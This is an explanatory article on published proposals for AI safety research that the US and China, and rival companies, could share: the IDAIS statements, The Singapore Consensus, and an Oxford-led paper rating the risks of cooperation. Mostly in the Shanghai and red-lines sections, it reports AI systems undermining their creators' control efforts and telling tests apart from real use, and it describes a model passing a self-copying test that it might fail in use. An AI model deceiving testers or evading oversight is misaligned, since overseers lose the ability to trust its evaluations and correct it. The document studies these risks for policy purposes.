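# Published lists of AI safety research areas proposed for cooperation among competitors

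## What the lists are and who writes them

Since October 2023, scientists, research institutes, governments and companies have published documents naming areas of AI safety research that competitors could pursue together or share. AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing harm through malfunction or misuse. The competitors are mainly the United States and China, and secondarily the companies racing to build the most capable models. Some of the documents are short statements signed by well-known people, and others are research agendas dozens of pages long. None is legally binding, so their influence depends on persuading ministers, research funders, company managers, and scientists considering joint projects with colleagues in Beijing.

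The standard comparison is with aircraft makers. Boeing and Airbus compete for airline orders but work together on safety information and standards. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference in Singapore, uses the two firms to explain why AI developers might do the same. As an invented example, suppose Airbus engineers discover that a speed sensor ices over in certain clouds. If they tell Boeing, they lose almost nothing, because airlines don't choose aircraft for their speed sensors. If they keep quiet and a Boeing crashes, frightened passengers will avoid Airbus jets too. The paper argues similarly that the damage from an AI accident or attack spreads, so no company or country gains from it. It uses the term *area of mutual interest* for research or information that developers would benefit from sharing widely.

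Some AI safety methods also improve the product, unlike a warning about an icy sensor, which will not help Boeing build a faster jet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from the University of Oxford, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training makes the model better behaved, but it also makes the model better at its work, a side effect called a *capability spillover*. Governments, unlike Boeing and Airbus, also worry that a rival may one day use what it has learned in a war.

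### Authors and readers

The best-known documents by scientists come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, hosts the series. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The participants write mainly for governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Venice, calls on states to act. After a meeting in Beijing six months earlier, the participants presented that meeting's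 statement in person to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

Research institutes tend to write for a more sceptical reader. Bucknall and Siddiqui's 20 co-authors include staff of Oxford, the research organisation RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group wants to help researchers and governments spot the dangers of a joint project before they start it. American institutes have also written reports for officials in Washington, in which they have to answer the objection that cooperation with China endangers national security.

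Governments sometimes convene the scientists or publish their own proposals. Singapore's government organised the conference behind *The Singapore Consensus*. The conference page, Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the aim as finding research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable, so that money and effort can be directed to them. China's government issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025.

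The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, so it is not a list of the kind described here, but *The Singapore Consensus* builds on its first edition. Bucknall and colleagues note that 30 countries, including both the United States and China, worked on the interim edition of May 2024. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries with nominees on its panel.

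Companies mostly take part through their employees. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to *The Singapore Consensus* in 2025, each in a personal capacity. Contributors to the second edition, in 2026, also included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Companies have also signed texts of their own, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Rivalry inside one country can be an obstacle too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

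Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so a recommendation that appears in more than one is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the contributors were unconnected. Bengio helped to found IDAIS, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the planning committee of *The Singapore Consensus* and co-wrote the Oxford paper. Sören Mindermann also co-wrote the Oxford paper and helped to coordinate the writing of the *Consensus*, which cites that paper for its idea of mutual interest. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum. It is still meaningful that prominent Chinese scientists, including Yao and Zhang, keep putting their names to these documents.

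### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In *Track I* talks, officials from different governments meet, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In *Track II* talks, all the participants are experts from outside government, who can propose ideas that no government has approved. *Track 1.5* talks include both officials and outsiders.

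Bucknall and colleagues class the Venice meeting as Track II, but policymakers joined on the second day, and an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed the statement. The Singapore conference was closer to Track 1.5 because staff of government safety institutes worked alongside academics and company researchers. Some authors also work on dialogues. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote the Oxford paper, convenes Track II dialogues, according to the author biography in Carnegie's notice of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026). At government level, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

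The word "cooperation" covers two different activities. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* to mean that parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and *collaboration* to mean that they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking any joint project. Their example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models. They admit that scholars do not use these words consistently.

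The distinction matters because joint testing brings one side's experts into contact with the other side's models, tools or methods, whereas two countries can adopt the same rule on reporting AI accidents without opening their laboratories to each other.

### The main documents

| Date | Document | Author | Type | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Government proposal | China alone |
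| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | IDAIS | Scientists' statement | Scientists from the US, China, the UK, Canada and Europe |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | IDAIS | Scientists' statement | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies | Voluntary company pledge | AI developers |
| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | IDAIS | Scientists' statement | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts |
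| April 2025 | Oxford-led paper on rivals and AI safety | Bucknall and colleagues | Research paper | 22 authors at universities and institutes |
| April 2025 (conference) | *The Singapore Consensus* | Tegmark and colleagues | Research agenda | More than 100 people from 11 countries |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | IDAIS | Scientists' statement | Chinese and international scientists and governance experts |
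| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government | Government proposal | China alone |
| July 2026 | *The Singapore Consensus*, second edition | Scientists convened by Singapore | Research agenda | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| September 2026 | Proposal for an AI incident alert system | US and Chinese governments | Track I proposal | US and China |

### The kinds of research

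A few research areas recur in most of these documents, and a hypothetical model can illustrate them. Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

The company starts with *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers rely on *elicitation*, techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, because a model that fails a plain question may succeed with better tools or more time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This has made testing less dependable, and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

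The results are of little use until someone decides how much risk is too much. A *risk threshold* is a measured level of risk or capability at which the developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back. A *red line* is a stricter limit, a behaviour or capability that no AI system may ever show or have. A company's *safety framework* is its published rules for identifying and managing severe risks, including its thresholds and what it will do on reaching them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

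Other research tries to change the model or to understand it. *Alignment* research tries to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. *Interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In the virus case, it might help show whether a model that declines to answer lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. *Model security* protects the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's consent and train away its safeguards.

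*Incident reporting* means recording serious failures and misuse once the model is in use, and telling others about them. *Verification* means checking a claim that another party makes about its AI systems or chips, such as how much computing power went into training a model. One way to do that is with a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a feature built into chips that reports or limits what they are used for. The word "verification" causes confusion because Tegmark and colleagues use it in the engineering sense of showing that a system meets its specification, while Bucknall and colleagues also use it for checks on whether states keep their agreements.

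### Three separate claims

Proposals for shared safety research often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a topic is important, that rivals would gain from working on it together, and that the results are safe to share.

A research topic is important if it addresses a serious risk that present methods do not deal with. A long research agenda can consist almost entirely of such topics. Tegmark and colleagues mark some topics in their agenda as areas of mutual interest, starting with risk thresholds, but say that they do not mark every example. A reader therefore cannot tell whether they judged an unmarked topic not to be of mutual interest or did not assess it.

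The argument for mutual gain depends on rivals getting something by working together that they could not get by working apart. Verification is probably the clearest example. A government has little reason to trust an inspection device that its rival designed alone, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that developing verification methods jointly could make both sides more willing to rely on them. The argument is harder to make for research that laboratories on both sides already publish, since each can read the other's papers.

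Bucknall and colleagues ask whether results are safe to share with a rival, which depends on what the rival could do with them and with anything else it learned along the way. They say that they do not investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so a favourable verdict from them means that the risks look manageable but leaves open whether the work is worth doing.

One of their examples is estimating how badly AI-assisted hackers could damage a country's digital infrastructure. This is clearly important, and two countries facing the same criminals might both learn from a joint study. But a good estimate may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, including weak points that neither government would want to show the other. By contrast, written protocols and best practices are fairly safe to draft together because they record what all the parties already know. For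 the same reason, the parties shouldn't expect to learn much from them, but they do gain a common rule.

"Mutual interest" covers both the second claim and the third, since a developer that shares out of self-interest must expect to gain something and lose little. But sometimes one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which an official in Beijing could see as a reason to say very little.

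## The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS has met five times since 2023, and each meeting has ended with a joint statement. The demands have become more specific and more urgent. In 2023 the scientists wanted governments to register the most capable models. By 2026 they were warning that, within a year, people with hardly any resources would have some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have.

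### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the meeting's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Besides the four conveners, the signatories included Max Tegmark of MIT, Dawn Song of Berkeley and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield from the West, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, from China.

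They gave several reasons for acting: users could already bypass developers' safety filters easily, models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and future systems might escape human control. They also worried that AI systems that did exactly what their makers wanted could still destabilise existing institutions. This concern does not reappear in the Beijing, Venice or London texts.

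They mostly asked for domestic regulation. They said governments should require developers to register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. Governments should also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of the most advanced models should convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems will not cross defined red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must shut down every copy at once, and governments should cooperate to preserve the ability to do this. Russell said that developers who cannot show their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

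The signatories named alignment, resistance to attackers and to rare failures, and human control as research areas. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. They called AI safety a "global public good" and wanted advances in it "shared widely", and they named no exceptions.

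### Beijing, March 2024

The Oxford signatories had asked for red lines without drawing any. They drew five at the next meeting, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the red lines are:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building other systems that are as capable or more so.
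- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
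- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the one against deception, because regulators cannot enforce a limit on self-copying against a system that can hide its ability to copy itself. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, which testers can look for before release, even in a model that has never done harm. The line on power seeking forbids conduct instead, and someone would have to decide how much influence is undue. For example, an AI system that manages a company's advertising gains influence whenever the company gives it a bigger budget.

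The scientists justified the red lines by analogy with the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides coordinated to help avert a nuclear war. Under their enforcement plan, countries would adopt matching rules at home, an international audit would check those rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The participants also proposed visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops for joint scientific work. They repeated the Oxford request that developers and governments put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

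Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed for the first time in Beijing, according to FAR.AI's list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. So did Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. The Chinese signatories also included people from companies that sell AI models, among them Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

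### Venice, September 2024

The participants went to Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Hinton, Xue, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed again. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Tang Jie of Zhipu AI; Sam Bowman of Anthropic; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

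IDAIS made three proposals in Venice. Under *emergency preparedness agreements*, national AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body and commit to a minimum set of precautions. A *safety assurance framework* would require developers to prove that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it. *Independent research on safety and verification* would develop ways for countries to check claims made by developers and, eventually, by other countries.

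To see how these would work together, suppose the company from the previous section, which fears its next model could help an amateur make a virus, is American. Under the preparedness agreements, it registers the model with an American authority. Its tests then show that the model has passed an *early-warning threshold*, a level of capability at which a red line may be close. Limited testing would have been enough below the threshold, but the company must now submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors get access to the company's staff, systems and records, and the government may require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it.

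The checks continue after release. The signatories expected AI systems to interact with one another in ways hard to predict from testing, so they wanted automatic monitoring that can shut a model down when someone uses it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. If the model helps start an outbreak anyway, the American authority reports the incident to its counterparts abroad, and they all follow a contingency plan they drew up in advance.

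Under the first two proposals alone, officials in Beijing would have only America's word that any of this had happened. The third is meant to address this by having researchers develop audits, software records and hardware-enabled mechanisms that confirm a claim without exposing the secrets behind it. Governments would use these first on their own developers and later on each other, for example to check a declared large training run. The international body could then make the methods part of its standards and, as in the Beijing plan, tie market access to compliance. To keep the research independent, the signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay for it through dedicated funds, which would grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development.

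The safety case is the weak point. The signatories conceded that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and that the science needed to control advanced AI does not exist yet. A regulator who applied their standard strictly might therefore have to refuse every model above the threshold. The signatories may have found that acceptable, since in the longer term they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

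The most important sentence for competitors in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety is a request that states "carve out" AI safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the contest over capabilities. The statements do not define the boundary between the two.

### Shanghai, July 2025

Tests and safety cases work only if a model's behaviour during testing is a fair guide to its behaviour afterwards. By the Shanghai meeting, the participants had begun to doubt this. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, summarised it in its *Special Edition*, a review of that month's World AI Conference. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, but in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their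 creators' safety and control efforts. They reasoned from this that systems more intelligent than humans might escape human control or serve criminals, as 古 (2025) reported for a Chinese news site in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*.

The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, much as in Venice, for red lines on behaviour that outsiders can verify, and for investment in AI that is *safe by design*. The last two requests follow fairly directly from the evidence of deception. If a model refuses when testers invite it to copy itself to another server, but it can detect that it is being tested, its refusal is weak evidence of what it will do in use. The developer may honestly report that the model passed, but a foreign government would still have little reason to feel reassured. It needs a check that doesn't depend on the developer's word or on how the model behaves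 in tests.

Deception also weakens the usual way of making models safe, which is to train a powerful system first and then find and correct its faults, because a deceptive model may hide them. Safe-by-design research tries to build systems whose safety comes from the way they are made, so that less depends on finding faults afterwards. Apart from verification, it is the closest thing to a technical research programme in the first four statements.

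Hinton, Yao and Russell signed the Shanghai statement, as did Bengio, who took part remotely. Other signatories included Xue, Fu, Zhu Yibo of the Chinese company Stepfun, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, signed as well.

### London, April 2026

Nine months later, the subject changed from deception by AI systems to their misuse by people. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the meeting at the Royal Society. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full text of the London Declaration in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Bengio, Yao,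 Zhang and Russell all signed it.

The signatories turned to misuse because they thought it was already a danger. Frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and some could carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. They wrote that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They thought some damage was now likely and that urgent action could only limit it.

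They expected biology to follow the same course more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from performing well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. By mid-2025, models could help untrained people through some steps of laboratory work. Other AI systems, trained on genomes, had generated viable new organisms.

| Type of measure | Priorities on cyberattacks | Priorities on biological misuse |
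|---|---|---|
| Testing | Build domestic capacity to test models for cyberattack abilities | Build domestic capacity to test how far models help experts and non-experts, with early access for authorities to the riskiest systems |
| Release and access | Set thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release; give trusted defenders access first; check users' identities | Limit the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to vetted users |
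| Safeguards in the model | None listed | Train models to refuse dangerous requests; filter dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models |
| Defence | Protect critical infrastructure; replace old systems; rewrite code in safer programming languages | Improve detection, containment and response, especially where biosecurity is weak |
| Work across borders | Share signs of AI-enabled attacks and disclose software flaws | Coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material |

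Several of these are firmer than anything in the earlier statements. The signatories wanted a legal compact to set the cyber thresholds because they no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them. The proposal to screen DNA orders is also concrete. Firms that make genetic material would check whether a customer was buying the parts of a dangerous virus, and buyers in other countries could exploit a gap in one country's rules.

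Two years earlier, many of the same people had written that no AI system should be *able* to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. In London they did not say whether any system had become able to do so. They concentrated on who may use the systems and how well the targets are defended, priorities that make most sense if AI systems will continue to have such abilities.

The focus on non-state actors also makes cooperation easier, because Washington and Beijing accuse each other of hacking but neither wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. The English version of the text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese version defines them as actors who lack a government's authorisation. A private firm that hacks under contract to a state might fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. An agreement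 on sharing information about attackers would have to settle that difference.

### The case for shared safety

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets supply too few lighthouses, the textbook example, because each shipowner would like someone else to build them. The signatories argue that AI safety has the same problem on a world scale. A company that discovers how to stop models from helping with bioweapons pays the full cost of the work, while people everywhere benefit. Companies and countries acting alone will therefore spend too little, which is why the scientists keep asking for minimum budgets and common funds.

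A country cannot protect itself just by being careful with its own AI. An engineered virus would cross borders whichever country's model had helped design it, and so would an AI system that copied itself out of its developer's control. Even a contained disaster would hurt competitors. In London the signatories pointed to Chernobyl, a Soviet accident that still damages the reputation of much safer reactors elsewhere. Xue made a related argument about *The Singapore Consensus*, saying that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

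Supporters add that rivals have cooperated before. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Nathan Gardels's magazine Noema, makes the fullest comparison, likening IDAIS to a Cold War conference of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the comparison comes from an interested party. The scientists in Venice drew the narrower lesson that states have been able to make specific agreements despite wider hostility when they trusted the methods for checking them.

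This is a strong argument for wanting a rival to be safe, but a weaker one for sharing any particular piece of research. Some safety methods also make models more capable, and a test for bioweapon skills may teach its readers something about bioweapons, so whether safety research is a public good has to be decided separately for each method.

### What the statements leave open

The statements mostly name goals, such as human control, and institutions, such as registers, funds and an international body, rather than specific research topics. The 2024 red lines statement recommends exchanges of visiting researchers but does not specify what they should study. The London text is the most practical. It calls on researchers to improve the filtering of dangerous biology from training data, measure how well filtering works at full scale, and publish their tools openly.

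The scientists have never presented the statements as complete. They called the Beijing list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it, and they described the London cyber measures as illustrative steps. A one- or two-page text that dozens of people must approve in three days is also poorly suited to setting out a research agenda. Several signatories, including Bengio and Tegmark, helped write the much more detailed agenda in *The Singapore Consensus*.

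The scientists have said even less about what rivals should keep from each other. In Beijing they wanted to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies, and in Venice they asked for verification methods that protect privacy. The London signatories went furthest, proposing to restrict hazardous biological datasets to vetted users and to keep research on biological defence from advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product. But these limits are aimed mainly at terrorists and criminals. The main proposals from the five meetings give no guidance on, for example, whether an American official should show a Chinese laboratory a new way of drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

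Hinton offered a partial reply at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where he suggested that countries share their findings on keeping AI benign (崔, 沈 and 陈, *共同推进人工智能发展和治理*). Each country could then keep its other research to itself, provided that someone can tell the two kinds of research apart. The organisers' fullest reply is the Oxford-led paper, separate from the statements, about which kinds of safety research rivals can share without too much risk. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai, is one of its two lead authors.

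The signatories, who include Yao and Hinton, are also individuals, so their call for model registration does not bind any government. The organisers reported that the Chinese officials who heard the red lines presented in Beijing responded with enthusiasm, but this did not commit the officials to anything. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, but Concordia AI notes that the official accounts omit which safety risks they discussed. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, whose government would have to agree to most of what the scientists propose.

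Since then, some of the ideas have gained wider support. In September 2025, Bengio and Hinton joined more than 200 scientists and politicians in calling for global rules on AI (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). Lim and Kok describe an alert system for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments proposed a year later. It resembles the incident reporting in the Venice plan, but this does not show that the scientists persuaded the governments, since two governments that fear the same hackers could have had the idea themselves.

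## The Oxford-led test of which research rivals can share

The IDAIS statements leave open which safety research a country could safely share with a rival. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues proposed a way to decide. They rated four kinds of research already suggested for joint work against four ways that working with a rival could go wrong. They judged verification and written protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. No rating was higher than moderate, and they say governments need not avoid the two harder areas.

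They thought a new test was necessary because the existing rules are so general. An American professor who wants to work with a colleague in Beijing may have to check the colleague's name and university against sanctions lists, ask about military links, and consider whether anyone could misuse the results. The professor may also have to consult the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of export-controlled items. But few of these rules deal with the details of a particular technology. The professor could not learn from them whether a joint study of how models deceive their testers would also make Chinese models more capable.

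### How much the two countries already work together

American and Chinese academics wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has remained so since. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

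Both sets of figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO defines AI safety very broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model searches for articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and sometimes picks the wrong ones. The model found about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 30% had authors at American organisations and 12% at Chinese ones, but the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

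With a definition that broad, a joint paper on helping image-recognition software cope with blurry photographs might well count as safety cooperation. The data show that academics from the two countries can work together on research they intend to publish. They are weak evidence about cooperation in areas where much of the work is never published, such as tests for bioweapon skills. The two governments have also cooperated much less than their academics. AI first became a topic at a summit between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023.

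### Four ways cooperation can go wrong

The authors' four risks are:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** Joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. This would bother a country that wanted to keep the gain for itself. If the new capability is dangerous enough, it may also be a reason not to do the research even alone.
- **Advancing a rival's capabilities.** The rival may catch up or pull ahead by using the results, or by using knowledge and computing power that it received for the project. The country in the lead has the most to lose.
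- **Exposing sensitive information.** The work may reveal secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- **Giving an opening for harm.** A partner may use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory Microsoft set up in China in 1998, illustrates the difference between the first two, although it was not a safety project. In 2015 one of its teams, led by Kaiming He, advanced the global frontier by introducing deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved deep learning around the world. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. An American official worried about the rival's gain would probably care more about Lee's career than about the residual networks paper, which Americans could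 read too.

### The ratings

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
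| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification does well because, for example, a method for checking how much computing power China used to train a model would not teach American engineers how to build a better one. The parties can also agree in advance what to check. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

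They admit several exceptions. *Formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, may uncover properties that nobody knew the system had, some of which might help to improve it. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn what security systems it has and where its hardware is vulnerable. Designing a verification device for a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, though some researchers are working on devices that do not depend on its design.

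Backdoors are a more serious problem. If Chinese engineers help to write the software that checks whether China is keeping an agreement, they could hide a flaw that makes it report compliance while China cheats. The Americans might then be worse off than with no software, because they would trust the result. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This should help with software, which outsiders can read line by line, but it would be harder to do with a finished chip.

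Protocols get the lowest rating on every risk because they record shared knowledge. This category includes companies' safety frameworks, standards for reporting incidents, and international reviews of the scientific literature.

The main drawback is politics. Governments and companies sometimes use standards to help themselves at others' expense. The paper's example is a World Trade Organization agreement that directs countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to stop governments favouring their own firms. In practice, according to the paper, Chinese actors have pushed certain standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the agreement then gives them cover for imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. The paper adds that such abuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. Political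 bargaining can also make the science in a protocol worse.

One of their proposals fits badly in this category. They suggest joint research on cryptography for protecting model weights, and on ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. This would be new research, and they warn that it could reveal weaknesses in existing security systems unless the partners limit it to high-level standards. The minimal ratings for protocols make more sense for an agreed list of good practices.

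Infrastructure here means shared computers and software for safety research. Software that speeds up safety experiments may also speed up ordinary AI development, but probably not by much, because so much similar software already exists. A rival could use a shared computing cluster for its own projects, but its partners would have a fair chance of noticing. The ratings are worse for secrets and sabotage, because countries may have to describe their existing systems, and a partner could tamper with a shared system or use it to build something harmful.

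Some infrastructure is much safer to share than this. Britain's AI safety institute developed a testing platform called *Inspect*, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed one called *Project Moonshot*. The authors think sharing platforms like these would probably not expose national secrets. They also see less risk in jointly testing the systems that monitor AI models than in jointly testing the models themselves.

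### A definition and a technique compared

Evaluations vary even more. Suppose American and Chinese officials are considering two projects. In one, they would agree on a definition of an "AI incident" so that the two countries could compare records. In the other, an American testing institute would show Chinese colleagues a new elicitation technique it uses to test whether a model can help plan a biological attack.

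The technique might make models more capable, though the definition would not. Researchers testing language models found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. The authors still rate this risk as only minimal to moderate for evaluations, because developers who set out to improve a model achieve much more than testers do by accident.

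A shared definition would not put China ahead, since both countries know what AI failures look like. But if only the Americans know the technique, sharing it could improve Chinese models while doing nothing for American ones. A good test can also help someone trying to build a model with dangerous abilities, because its scores show whether they are succeeding.

The officials could agree on a definition without exchanging secrets if they left out military accidents. They would have to be more careful with the reports themselves, and any reporting agreement would need to specify which details to share and with whom. The elicitation technique could expose secrets immediately. Testers need specialist knowledge of pathogens to judge whether a model's plan would work, and their questions and marking scheme would reveal some of it. The Americans could protect that knowledge by demonstrating the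 technique on a harmless chemistry problem instead, but the Chinese researchers would still learn the technique.

A negotiator might do some harm by pushing for a definition that leaves out the failures most common among their own country's companies. The risk from the technique depends on how the institute shares it. A written description would give Chinese testers no access to American systems, but a joint test on an unreleased American model would let them tamper with the model or the testing equipment. The authors think such tampering would be unlikely to go completely undetected.

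The definition easily passes the test. The technique does worst on the risk of helping a rival, and Bucknall and colleagues say that sharing such techniques could be particularly sensitive. But they rate that risk as only minimal to moderate for evaluations overall, because the category also includes work such as tests for biased answers. An official who relied on the table alone would underestimate the danger of this project.

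### How far to trust the ratings

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and call the table a preliminary assessment. They do not define "minimal" or "moderate" or measure how much a project would help a rival. Another group of experts could reasonably disagree with some of the sixteen entries, and the gaps between the areas are small. Verification and evaluations get the same rating for harm and differ by only half a step on each of the other risks.

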